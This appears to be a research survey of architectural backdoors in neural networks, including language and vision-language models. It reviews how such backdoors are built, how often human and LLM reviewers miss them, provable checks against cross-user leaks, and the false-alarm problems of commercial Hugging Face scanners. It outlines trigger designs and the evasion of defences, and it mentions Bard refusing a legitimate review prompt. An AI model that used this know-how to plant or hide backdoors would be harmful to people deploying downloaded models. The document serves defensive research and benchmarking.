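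*A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack whose trigger changes no colour value by more than one step out of 255, so people can't see it. The team tested ResNet-18 on three image datasets but reported no ordinary ASR. Instead, they measured overall accuracy as they added the trigger to more classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 41% when five of the ten classes had the trigger. If the attack always succeeded and the other half of the pictures were unaffected, accuracy would be 40.5%, so the attack must have succeeded almost every time.

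STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two other methods flagged nothing. Ma and colleagues tried STRIP and a similar input filter, SCALE-UP, on 20 pictures from a single class. The results show that neither filter catches most of these triggers, but 20 pictures are too few to estimate a detection rate. They did not test retraining.

The newest set, from July 2026, comes from *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026). It includes backdoored image generators and models that combine pictures and text, such as CLIP, BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, by far the widest range of host models in any of these papers. The tasks include answering questions about pictures, generating images and ranking search results. Unlike the earlier attack papers, this one also includes a defence, which audits a model's executable logic and tracks its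 internal states.

Like ShadowLogic, Briglia and colleagues' attack adds a fixed vector to a middle layer when it detects a particular piece of text, but it stores the vector among the model's weights, as a bias. Resetting every weight would erase the vector, so under a strict definition the attack is a mixture of an architectural backdoor and a weight backdoor. The distinction matters little for the intended victims, who download a model because they can't afford to train one and so are unlikely to reset its weights. A benchmark would still need to label the attack as a mixture.

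### How well the sets would serve as benchmarks

| Set | Networks with the backdoor | Trained from scratch with the backdoor in place? | Defences run | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | VGG-11, AlexNet | Yes | None | Code |
| Langford and colleagues | Mainly ResNet18, plus AlexNet | Yes | Weight sandbox, code review by language models | Code |
| Pang and colleagues | One searched design | Yes | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning | None mentioned |
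| Clifford and colleagues | Image and text models, including BERT | Does not apply | None | None mentioned |
| Schulz and colleagues | Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.2 3B | No | None | None mentioned |
| Miah and Bi | BERT, DistilBERT, a small transformer | Yes | BDDR | Code and data |
| Ma and colleagues | ResNet-18 | No | STRIP, SCALE-UP, Neural Cleanse, Grad-CAM | None mentioned |

None of the researchers in this table tested a tool that checks the computational graph for a backdoor. Most of the defences they did test were designed for weight backdoors, and their failures were largely predictable from the design of the attacks.

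The sets are also smaller than they look for testing detectors that read the graph. Fifty training runs of one backdoored network provide 50 different examples for a detector that reads weights, but only one for a detector that reads the graph. Counted by graph, the 600 retraining runs of Bober-Irizar and colleagues contain a single backdoored design on one type of network. The twelve types from Langford and colleagues are the most varied collection, but they all use the same trigger and most use the same host.

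The main sets are also not independent of each other, because Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao and Robert Mullins co-wrote the papers on the checkerboard backdoor, the twelve types and ImpNet. The later papers openly correct the first, but a defence tuned to these sets would still be tuned to one research group's habits. The other teams mostly built one design each and tested it themselves, so outsiders have checked very few of the results.

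Clean models for comparison are easier to obtain here than in most backdoor research. Langford and colleagues can produce a clean model with identical weights by training from the same random seed, and the unmodified Phi-3 and Llama files are the clean counterparts for ShadowLogic. Like BackdoorBench, these sets lack clean models with unusual but harmless structures.

None of the papers in the table describes a list of the nodes that belong to each backdoor. For the designs with published code, someone could reconstruct this list by comparing the clean and backdoored versions. This is harder after export, when a compiler may have merged the added nodes with ordinary ones. Langford and colleagues note that the checkerboard backdoor, the first architectural backdoor, relies on operations that ONNX does not support. A graph inspector that accepts only ONNX files could not open it unless someone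 rewrote it.

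## Can people and language models spot a backdoor by reading the code?

In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues justified leaving out architectural backdoors on the grounds that a buyer can find them by inspecting the model's structure. Two of the teams that built such backdoors have results relevant to this claim, because they also asked people to find the backdoors in the source code.

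### The 2024 study

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, five PhD students and one graduate. For the study, the team built six backdoored networks meant to be hard to spot.

In the first task, participants saw the Python code of two networks, had a minute to read each, and said which they preferred and why. Nobody had told them about backdoors. They made 55 comparisons, 36 of which paired a backdoored network with a clean one. They chose the backdoored network in 12 of those (33%).

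A reviewer with no preference would choose the backdoored network half the time, so this result is less surprising than Langford and colleagues suggest. If anything, the participants leaned towards the clean networks, by 24 choices to 12. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The 33% is weak evidence about backdoors because the two networks in each pair had different designs. All ten participants who compared two clean networks, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer, chose the transformer. All seven who compared the backdoored MobileNetV2 with the clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, but they might have done the same without a backdoor. The most important reasons participants gave were simplicity, coding style and familiarity. Suspicion was the main reason for only five of the 36 choices, and four of those five favoured the clean network.

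For the second task, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and warned that the code might contain one. Participants then had two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious.

| Network | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected something harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
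| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All six backdoored networks | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| Eight clean networks | 25 | – | 10 |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is 11 of the 30 reviews of backdoored networks. Its printed totals are 10 and 19 instead of 11 and 17, but 11 fits both the rows and the percentage. The paper also gives the result as 10 out of 55, which understates the participants' performance because 25 of those reviews were of clean networks.

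Reviewers, most of them students, read code rather than a graph and noticed the injection in 37% of reviews. Childress and colleagues describe this result inaccurately in the Turing survey, writing that "only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected sub-graph".

The participants' 37% success rate at locating the backdoor is much better than chance, since a reviewer who pointed at random lines in a file of several hundred would almost never hit it. They were also somewhat better than chance at telling whether a network was backdoored at all. A coin toss would flag half of the backdoored networks and half of the clean ones. Participants suspected something in 40% of their reviews of clean networks and in between 60% and 80% of their reviews of backdoored ones, depending on how often someone suspected both the backdoor and a harmless part in the same review. But if they reviewed 1,000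 models of which ten were backdoored, they would raise about 396 false alarms and flag only six to eight of the ten, sometimes for the wrong reason.

Detection rates also varied widely between backdoors. Participants found the ones in EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt in eight of 11 reviews, but the other four in only three of 19. The Swin Transformer's backdoor relied on letters from other alphabets that look just like an "x". The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but five of the six reviewers still missed the backdoor. With a different mix of backdoors, the average detection rate could easily have been 20% or 70%.

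Participants who found the backdoor had little confidence in their answer about half the time. The harmless code they suspected most often was a standard snippet that downloads pre-trained weights from a link. This counts as a false alarm in the study, but the suspicion is sensible because downloaded weights can contain a weight backdoor.

Langford and colleagues say the study is too small for meaningful statistics and that readers should treat it as anecdotal. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 of 30 reviews is about 20% to 56%, and the real uncertainty is larger because only 11 people wrote the 30 reviews.

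### The 2026 study

Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with two of their backdoored models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. They fixed the main flaw in the earlier preference test by pairing each backdoored file with a clean version of the same file. The backdoor took up 1% to 1.5% of the original file and matched the style of the code around it. The 14 participants were ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry.

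Participants first had 15 minutes to read all four files and choose which version of each model they preferred, without any warning about backdoors. They preferred the backdoored version by 8 to 6 for Qwen3-VL and by 10 to 4 for BLIP. This is weak evidence that people prefer backdoored code, because 14 random choices would produce a split of 8 to 6 or wider 79% of the time, and 10 to 4 or wider 18% of the time.

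No participant raised a security concern at this stage, and the results suggest that the backdoor deterred few people. Some participants gave apparent extra features as a reason for their choice, so the backdoor may have looked like an improvement.

The researchers then warned the participants that there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes. One of the 14 found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people instead flagged harmless parts, including standard operations, but the paper doesn't give a number.

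One in 14 is 7%, but a sample this small leaves a wide range of possible detection rates. Suppose every reviewer has the same chance p of finding a backdoor. The exact 95% interval excludes values of p that would make the observed result too unlikely. At the lower limit, the chance that at least one of 14 reviewers succeeds is only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^14 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.2%.

At the upper limit, the chance that no more than one succeeds is 2.5%:

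(1 − p)^14 + 14p(1 − p)^13 = 0.025, so p ≈ 34%.

The result therefore supports the claim that most similar reviewers would miss such a backdoor under the same conditions. The 7% detection rate is only a rough estimate, since the true rate could be one in 500 or one in three. The calculation also assumes the 14 reviewers were a random sample, but they came from two university departments and from industry, and the paper doesn't describe a random selection.

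This 7% is a share of participants, while the 37% from 2024 is a share of reviews, so the two can't be compared directly. Each of the 14 participants had two backdoored files, so together they found one backdoor in 28 opportunities, or about 4%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 1 of 28 and 11 of 30. The later backdoors may have been better hidden, but the participants also had less time per file after the warning and were reading more complicated models.

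### Language models as reviewers

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave their six backdoored networks and two clean ones to the free versions of GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They used three prompts. In one, they asked whether there was anything suspicious in the architecture, and in another they asked the language model to identify a backdoor. In the last, they defined an architectural backdoor, gave an example of a trigger detector and asked whether the code contained anything similar.

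| Prompt | Backdoors GPT-3.5 found (of 6) | Backdoors Bard found (of 6) | Harmless parts GPT-3.5 named in the clean networks | Harmless parts Bard named in the clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything suspicious? | 0 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Identify a backdoor | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Definition and example | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

According to the paper's summary, language models outperform humans at this task. Bard found the backdoor in eight of 18 attempts (44%), compared with 37% for the human participants, and several of its other answers would have helped an expert find it. GPT-3.5 found it in only one of 18. The claim therefore holds only for Bard, and a few different answers would have erased its lead. The test also included only two clean networks, too few to estimate how often either model raises false alarms.

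Neither model did better with a more detailed prompt that included a definition and an example, and Bard twice refused to answer.

Langford and colleagues published the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, so the result can look more recent than it is. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The closest newer test covers a related attack. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues hid malicious logic in files that looked like ordinary model code. When a victim fine-tunes the model, the code makes it memorise passwords and other secrets from the training data. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro review the project 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither model recognised the attack in any review.

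This result is less damning than it sounds, because the prompt asked for a general safety review and did not mention backdoors, to imitate a user with no particular suspicion. A company that worried about backdoors would ask about them. In the one review that the paper reproduces at length, the model's output flagged that the code manipulated the training signal in a non-standard way. It rated this as a high risk and advised isolating the component, but attributed the problem to poor engineering. An expert who followed up on that warning might have discovered the attack.

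GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in 2024, when it flagged the lookalike letters in one network but suggested that they might be a typo. Scoring such answers as complete failures hides the difference between a reviewer who saw nothing and one who found the right lines but misjudged them. Langford and colleagues' separate category for helpful answers handles this well.

All 30 reviews also examined the same attack, so they show how consistently two models miss that one example but not how many different attacks the models would miss. Li and colleagues report no reviews of a clean project, so we can't tell whether the models would have described ordinary custom code in the same terms.

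Other recent tests involve more than reading source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tests AI agents on compiled programs, giving them the reverse-engineering tools that human specialists use. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 49% of the detection tasks. The backdoors were in ordinary software, but the task resembles looking for one that a compiler has added to a neural network. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 could run the suspect models and inspect their weights. It wrongly called 47 of 114 backdoored models clean, and correctly cleared 96 of 103 clean ones. Those backdoors were in the weights, so the results don't settle how well Opus 5.5 would read a computational graph.

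### What the reviewers were missing

Participants in both studies had very little time. The earlier study gave them two minutes for a file of several hundred lines, and the later one gave them five minutes for four files, which they had already read once. A security team about to deploy a model could spend days on it. Li and colleagues accept that a person who patiently traced the data through their code might find the attack.

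The studies also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Briglia and colleagues gave participants the exact files that might contain the backdoor. Someone who downloads a model would first have to find those files among everything else in the repository and the software it depends on.

The researchers did not teach participants where to look. Langford and colleagues suggest tracing only signals with a known meaning through the code, because a trigger detector needs such a signal. This should also work on Briglia and colleagues' backdoors, because their trigger check reads the input text directly. Neither team tested whether reviewers do better with this advice.

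A trusted reference version might make an even bigger difference. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on weight backdoors in which a language model saw pairs of models, one backdoored and one clean. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. The paired task is easier, since guessing gets half of the pairs right, but guessing would get all 17 right only about once in 131,000 attempts.

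Bulut's main experiment also used a reference. A script compared each fine-tuned model with the trusted original and summarised the changes in its weights on one page. A language model then read that page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Because there were so many clean models, the false positive rate of 2.2% is fairly precise (exact 95% interval about 0.9% to 4.5%). The 2024 study had only 25 reviews of clean networks, so its false positive rate of 40% could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 61%.

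But much of this success may be due to the comparison rather than the reader. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short set of fixed rules applied to the same page. For architectural backdoors, the equivalent would be a program that lists every difference between two files or graphs and leaves the reviewer to explain them.

The participants in the 2026 study had a clean version of each file, but nobody told them which version was clean, and the paper doesn't mention anyone using a tool to compare the two. The backdoor in Qwen3-VL consisted of a module of about 15 lines and four lines that used it, so a reviewer with a trusted original and a comparison tool would have had to judge about 20 lines instead of well over a thousand. Even then, the reviewer might mistake the addition for a legitimate feature, as some participants may have done.

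Both studies also left out graph viewers. Langford and colleagues recommend checking the compiled graph, where a separate branch is easier to see than in code, but warn that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. A fair test of graph viewers would need to include some harmless graphs like that one.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes a tool for catching backdoors in ordinary software. The tool reports a change only if it introduces behaviour that is both novel and atypical. Its evaluation covers detection under time limits, false alarms and how precisely the reports locate the backdoor, while neither study of human reviewers measured all three.

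In response to their participants' poor results, Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that tracks how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. It flagged 92.4% of triggered BLIP queries and 9.93% of clean ones. For Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. It could also usually identify the word that triggered the backdoor, which would give a code reviewer a useful clue. But the monitor can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it can't replace an inspection before the model goes into use.

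The two studies are good evidence against relying on a quick, unaided reading of the code. Even people who knew that there might be a backdoor usually missed it, and they often suspected harmless code instead. This weakens the argument that a benchmark can leave out architectural backdoors because a buyer would notice them. The studies are much weaker evidence that a buyer would miss a backdoor when comparing the delivered model with a trusted original, because neither study tested that. The buyer of a custom model with no trusted original is closer to the participants' position, but has more time.

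## Scans of public model repositories

Public repositories hold too many models for people to inspect by hand. On Hugging Face, the largest of them, anyone can upload or download a model, so several companies scan its files automatically. These scans test a defence on real models instead of ones researchers made for testing. But nobody knows in advance which models have backdoors, so the results alone can't give a true or false positive rate.

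One way to avoid this problem is to prove a property of each model. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) does this for one kind of backdoor and reports running the program on 1,680 public files. Commercial scanners cover a wider range of backdoors, but they only flag graphs that look suspicious, and a flag is hard to interpret without knowing how often the scanner is wrong.

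### Backdoors that cross between users

A company that runs a model for many users often processes several requests together in a batch to make better use of its hardware. The batch goes through the network in one pass, and the server then sends each answer to the right user. Each answer should depend only on that user's request.

Küchler and colleagues built architectural backdoors that break this separation. When the attacker's request starts with a trigger phrase, the added nodes can give the attacker another user's answer, replace that answer with the attacker's own, or steer it towards a chosen outcome, such as a refusal. The victim's request doesn't need to contain the trigger. In Gemma-2B, a language model with more than 4,000 operations, the first two attacks together needed 19 extra operations and added 8 KB to the 5.7 GB file.

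The trigger check compares a value inside the network with a constant measured from the trained model, so full retraining would probably disable it, as it would the language-model version of ShadowLogic. But a company that downloads a finished model to serve to its customers is unlikely to retrain it from scratch.

### How the Batch Isolation Checker works

The team's defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, tries to prove that no user's input can affect another user's output, rather than looking for triggers or suspicious nodes. It reads the model as an ONNX graph and works in three stages.

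The checker first labels each user in the batch with a number. For every array of values in the graph, it keeps a second array of the same shape, called a shadow tensor, that records which users could have influenced each value. The values in user 1's input start with label 1, those in user 2's input with label 2, and so on. The model's weights get a neutral label because they don't come from any user.

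The checker then follows the graph from input to output and works out the labels after each operation. The labels stay the same after an operation that changes each value separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding two values combines their labels. In a matrix multiplication, each result takes the labels of all the values that contributed to it. An operation that only rearranges values rearranges their labels in the same way.

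Finally, the checker compares the labels on the output with the expected ones. User 1's answer should have only label 1. If it also has label 2, user 2's data might have affected it, and the model fails the check.

Recording every label for every value would take a lot of memory, since a batch of 64 users has 2^64 possible sets of labels. The checker stores only the lowest and the highest label, which leaves about 2,000 possibilities. When an operation combines values a and b, the result has

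lowest = min(lowest of a, lowest of b)

highest = max(highest of a, highest of b).

A value from user 1 has the pair (1, 1). Multiplying it by a weight, which has the neutral label (+∞, −∞), gives (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)) = (1, 1), so the result still depends only on user 1. Adding a value from user 3 gives (1, 3), and the two different numbers show that at least two users have contributed. The pair doesn't show whether user 2 also contributed, but this doesn't matter because any mixture in the output is a failure. Later operations can never raise the first number or lower the second, so a mixed value can never be labelled as one user's data.

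In the attack that steals an answer, the added nodes select either the attacker's answer or the victim's, depending on whether the trigger is present. Since the proof has to hold for every possible input, the checker allows for both outcomes and gives the result both users' labels. It does this whatever the trigger is and however well the attacker has disguised the nodes.

A harmless model can also fail. If a network added user 2's value to user 1's and later subtracted it again, the final answer wouldn't depend on user 2 but would still be labelled as mixed. So although a pass proves that one user's data can't affect another's answer, a failure only justifies further investigation.

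### The run on 1,680 files

In May 2025, the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face had 546 repositories. Küchler and colleagues took the 519 with permissive licences. Many offered the same model at several levels of numerical precision, so the team kept only two levels. This left 1,680 files, totalling about a terabyte.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21.5% |
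| Leak found | 269 | 16.0% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 62.5% |

A file stayed in the scan only if it passed a validity check and the team could set a fixed size for every array in its graph. The team had to establish whether the model used batches and which input dimension separated the users. The checker also needed a labelling rule for every operation in the graph.

Almost two thirds of the files are in the last row, so coverage is the checker's main weakness as a tool for scanning a whole repository. The checker should do better on a single model that a company is about to use, because the company's engineers will know the input sizes and how the batches work. Missing rules for some operations would still be a problem. Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors, so speed would not be an obstacle.

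### Why 269 files leaked by accident

Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks to one standard operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantisation reduces the computing resources a model needs by rounding its values to fit into small integers. Dynamic quantisation sets the size of the rounding steps while the model is running. The operation finds the smallest and largest values in an array, divides the range between them into 255 equal steps, and rounds each value to the nearest step. The array contains the whole batch, so one user's values affect how everyone else's are rounded.

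Suppose Anna's values run from 0 to 2.55. If hers is the only request, each step is 0.01, and a value of 1.234 becomes 1.23. If Ben's request then joins the batch with a value of 25.5, each step becomes 0.1, and Anna's 1.234 becomes 1.2. Ben's data has changed a number inside Anna's computation, which could occasionally change her answer.

The leak has no trigger, and the researchers describe it as unintentional and potentially difficult to exploit. The checker was right to fail these files because they break the separation between users, but a backdoor benchmark would count them as clean models. The 269 files also aren't independent discoveries, because all the leaks have the same cause and the collection averages more than three files per repository.

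### What the proof covers

Küchler and colleagues did not measure how many of their own backdoors the checker detects, because it should detect all of them by construction. An attack that moves one user's data into another user's output must also move the label attached to that data.

The argument is sound if the software applies every rule correctly. Operations that copy values between positions need their own, more complicated rules, and the team's attacks use those operations. A mistake in one rule could make the checker miss an attack, so running it on the backdoored Gemma would have been a useful test of the code, even though the theoretical argument doesn't depend on it. The team has published the checker, so others can run this test.

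More seriously, the proof covers only leaks between users, and almost every other architectural backdoor affects only the person whose input contains the trigger. In the security camera model, a red square in a picture changes the answer for that same picture. The labels stay as they should be, so the model would pass. Models with the checkerboard backdoor, the twelve types from Langford and colleagues, or ShadowLogic would also pass, as long as the added nodes didn't mix data from different users. Any of the 361 files that passed could contain such a backdoor.

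The method would be hard to extend to these attacks. The checker relies on a simple rule about which data must never affect which output. A user's own input is supposed to affect that user's answer, so a backdoor that acts through that input breaks no such rule.

Even for leaks between users, the proof has conditions:

- It applies only to the input sizes that the team checked. An attacker could make a backdoor that works only at other sizes, so a company would have to check every size it uses.
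- It assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, which rules out attacks like ImpNet.
- It does not cover models in which the size of an array depends on the user's data.
- It ignores indirect leaks, such as differences in how long an answer takes.

Within these limits, a proof is better evidence than a high detection rate on known attacks, because it also covers triggers and designs that nobody has thought of yet.

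### What the commercial rules look for

The security company Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face with its tool Guardian in October 2024. The company's rule for architectural backdoors in ONNX files is PAIT-ONNX-200, and it later added a similar rule, PAIT-TF-200, for TensorFlow files. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* defines an architectural backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output". Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* now gives the same definition.

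The definition fits the security camera model well, but not shared-path backdoors or HiddenLayer's output-based one, which have no separate path from input to output. Parallel paths are also common in legitimate networks, so a scanner that followed the definition literally would miss some backdoors and flag many harmless models.

Guardian may well do something more sophisticated, but in describing the rule, neither company explains how the scanner distinguishes a malicious path from a harmless one or gives a true or false positive rate. They advise users to inspect a flagged model in the graph viewer Netron or contact its creator, which leaves the difficult judgement to the user.

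Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* puts such findings in a category for models "specifically designed to support alternative or hidden paths". That phrase describes intent, but a graph can only show that a second path exists.

The software company JFrog also scans models on Hugging Face. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists three ways an attacker might build such a backdoor: hidden layers that activate under certain conditions, structures that bypass important computations, and conditional paths that only particular inputs trigger. The list covers more than a path from input to output, but it comes with no detection method or error rates.

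JFrog (2025) explains how it reduces false alarms for some other threats. Its scanner extracts code hidden in a model file, decompiles it and examines what it would do. This suits pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file. But an ONNX backdoor made of ordinary operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, contains no separate code to extract.

### What Guardian's totals count

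Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. The scans found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, an average of almost seven per affected model.

These totals cover every kind of issue Guardian looks for, including code that runs when someone loads a model and archives that can write files to the user's computer. Protect AI doesn't give a separate figure for architectural backdoors, so their number can't be determined from these totals.

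Childress and colleagues use the totals misleadingly in the introduction to their survey, where they write that Guardian flagged all these issues "for architectural-backdoor–like sub-graphs". They also quote the company as having "identified additional architectural backdoors" in ONNX and TensorFlow models. In the original, those words are the heading of an item about a new feature that extends the detector from ONNX to other formats. The item doesn't report any backdoored models.

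Childress and colleagues also contradict themselves in the survey about what the flags mean. In one section, they treat the flagged models as suspicious, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the branches. In the next, they call Protect AI's findings "the first confirmed examples" of backdoors added by compilers in the wild, but the evidence supports only the first description.

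Guardian flags risky features regardless of intent, which causes part of the confusion. Protect AI defends this policy by pointing out that attackers can disguise harmful code. The policy is reasonable for code that runs when a model loads, because such code can do serious damage and most models don't need it. It is harder to defend for parallel paths, which are a normal part of network design.

### Three kinds of flagged model

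NVIDIA's *GEAR-SONIC* is a controller that lets humanoid robots walk, crawl and copy a person's movements. NVIDIA distributes it as ONNX files, with encoders, decoders and a planner. According to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026), a scan of the model on 27 July 2026 returned the result "Suspicious" under PAIT-ONNX-200.

The entry is titled "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor", as if the finding were confirmed, but it doesn't identify the file or nodes responsible and gives no trigger or example of bad behaviour. There may be an innocent explanation, because the controller accepts commands from a keyboard, a gamepad or a virtual-reality headset, and a network that handles several kinds of input could easily have parallel branches. Neither the flag nor this explanation establishes whether NVIDIA's model has a backdoor.

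In another case, a Hugging Face user called hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about an architectural-backdoor warning on its text model potion-base-8M, in *security warning on model.onnx*. The lab said it believed the warning was a false positive. It linked to the code that had produced the ONNX file and suggested that the scanner had reacted to the model's unconventional way of processing text.

Minish Lab has an obvious interest in saying so, but an independent researcher could check by exporting the model again with the published code and comparing the two graphs. If they matched, the flagged structure would come from the lab's own code, which anyone can inspect. Extra nodes in the published file would make the warning look much more serious.

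The last group consists of small game-playing agents. Childress and colleagues give SoccerTwos.onnx as their example of a model flagged for an architectural backdoor. Unity, the company behind the game engine, has a file of that name in its *MLAgents-SoccerTwos* repository, and Hugging Face marks one file there as suspicious. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* (2024) and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* (2024) record the same flag for models that two other people uploaded. SnowballTarget and Pyramids are also training environments for Unity's agents.

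The rule probably matches some structure that Unity's export software gives all these models. It is less likely that separate attackers chose three toy games. Exporting a new, untouched agent and scanning it would test this. If the scanner flagged that agent too, the export software would explain the whole group of warnings.

These cases also suggest that, to confirm a flag, an analyst would have to locate the suspicious nodes, work out what condition activates them, and produce an input that makes the model misbehave. The graph helps because the analyst can read the condition from it instead of guessing the trigger. Without this confirmation, a benchmark built from suspicious uploads, as some have proposed, would be full of models whose true labels are unknown.

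A model that scanners don't flag isn't necessarily safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners and found both false positives and false negatives. It also reports that Protect AI's scanner displayed "No issue" for formats it didn't support, which a user could easily take to mean that the scanner had examined the file and found nothing wrong.

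### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very good scanner would produce mostly false alarms if architectural backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository has a million models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be excellent compared with most detectors in the research literature. On average, the scanner would flag 95 backdoored models and 9,999 clean ones.

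It would flag 95 of the 100 backdoored models. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, or 9,999. The share of flags that are right would be

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.94%.

More than 99 of every 100 flagged models would be clean. If an expert needed half an hour per model, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours.

The figure of 100 in a million is invented, since nobody knows the real number. A scan for ordinary malware gives a rough comparison. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 recently uploaded models from three public sites and watched what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, or about 280 in a million. Architectural backdoors are probably rarer, because putting malware in a model file is a well-known attack that benefits the attacker immediately. If ten in a million models had an architectural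 backdoor, fewer than one in a thousand flagged models would actually contain one.

Ali and Case's scanner would not help to find architectural backdoors that only change a model's output, such as from "person" to "not person". It reports a model only when it detects harmful activity on the system, such as an attempt to give an outsider control of the computer. But their standard of proof is good, and the closest equivalent for an architectural backdoor would be a trigger that demonstrably works.

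The scan in the example would still be useful because it would make the search almost a hundred times more efficient. A random model has a one in 10,000 chance of being backdoored, while a flagged one has a chance of about one in 106. The 9,999 false alarms may not all need separate investigations. If thousands of them come from one export tool, as the Unity cases suggest, someone could explain them together.

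For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean model in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low, testers would need more than 31,000 clean models, even if the scanner raised no false alarms. A test with a few hundred clean models is far too small to show this.

False alarms are already a problem with other kinds of threat. JFrog examined the models that Hugging Face marked as unsafe after scanning their pickle files and concluded that more than 96% of the warnings were false. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an incentive to find fault with others, and the figure does not cover ONNX models. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including popular legitimate ones, and argued that users learn to ignore the label. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging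 Face also fails to flag some malicious models.

### Test files with known answers

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, measured the errors of three open-source scanners by testing them on files with known contents. They made 170 synthetic files in pickle and PyTorch formats and grouped variants of the same file into families. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten were deliberately damaged files with no security label.

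One scanner, ModelAudit, detected all 70 malicious families but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Another, ModelScan, gave only correct verdicts but reached one for just 67 of the 135 labelled families, so excluding unfinished scans would give it a perfect score. The checker by Küchler and colleagues also produced no result for many of its files (1,050 of 1,680).

Lan and colleagues also separate what a file could do from what it does. ModelAudit's false alarms came from harmless files that used custom features an attacker could also use, so the warnings weren't baseless. They might suit someone who wants to avoid all risky features, but not someone who wants to know which models are malicious. Scanners for architectural backdoors need the same distinction. The study left out ONNX files, so it doesn't show how well any scanner detects backdoors in the graph.

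Layerfault, a project that publishes synthetic files on Hugging Face for testing scanners, is a small attempt at ground truth that includes ONNX. Each file comes with the correct answer. One of them, *format-onnx-clean-control*, is a harmless ONNX file that a scanner should pass. Its description gives a ground-truth identifier and names one rule that should recognise the file's structure as valid and another, for custom operations, that should not trigger. The description also says that Layerfault's own scanner may not yet have a detector for every problem in the collection.

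Writing down the expected result in advance is good practice, and including clean files lets researchers count false alarms. But this control only tests whether a scanner wrongly reports a custom operation. A scanner could pass it and still flag every agent exported from Unity. Testing for that mistake would require harmless files with parallel paths and backdoored files in which similar paths respond to a trigger.

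## What a benchmark for architectural backdoors would have to measure

Developers of graph scanners need harmless files that look suspicious, and existing collections contain few of them. The table compares the main collections on this and other points that affect how useful a test result is. The last column lists the defence tasks that each collection's makers scored.

| Collection | Where the backdoor enters | Host networks | Ground truth | Clean controls | Adaptive attackers | Tasks scored |
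|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Training | Image, text, malware and agent networks | Which models are backdoored | About half the models | Limited | Detection, later removal |
| BackdoorBench | Training | Image classifiers | Backdoored models, poisoned pictures | Standard structures | Some evasive attacks | Mainly removal |
| TrojanZoo | Training, plus one added module | Image classifiers | Backdoored models, trigger pixels | Standard structures | For a weight attack | Detection, removal |
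| NeurIPS 2022 challenge | Training | Image classifiers | Backdoored models, target classes, triggers | Half the networks in the main track | For weight attacks | Detection |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Architecture code | VGG-11, AlexNet | The added branch | Same networks without it | No | None |
| Langford and colleagues | Architecture code | Mainly ResNet18 | The added nodes | Twins with identical weights | No | Detection and location in code |
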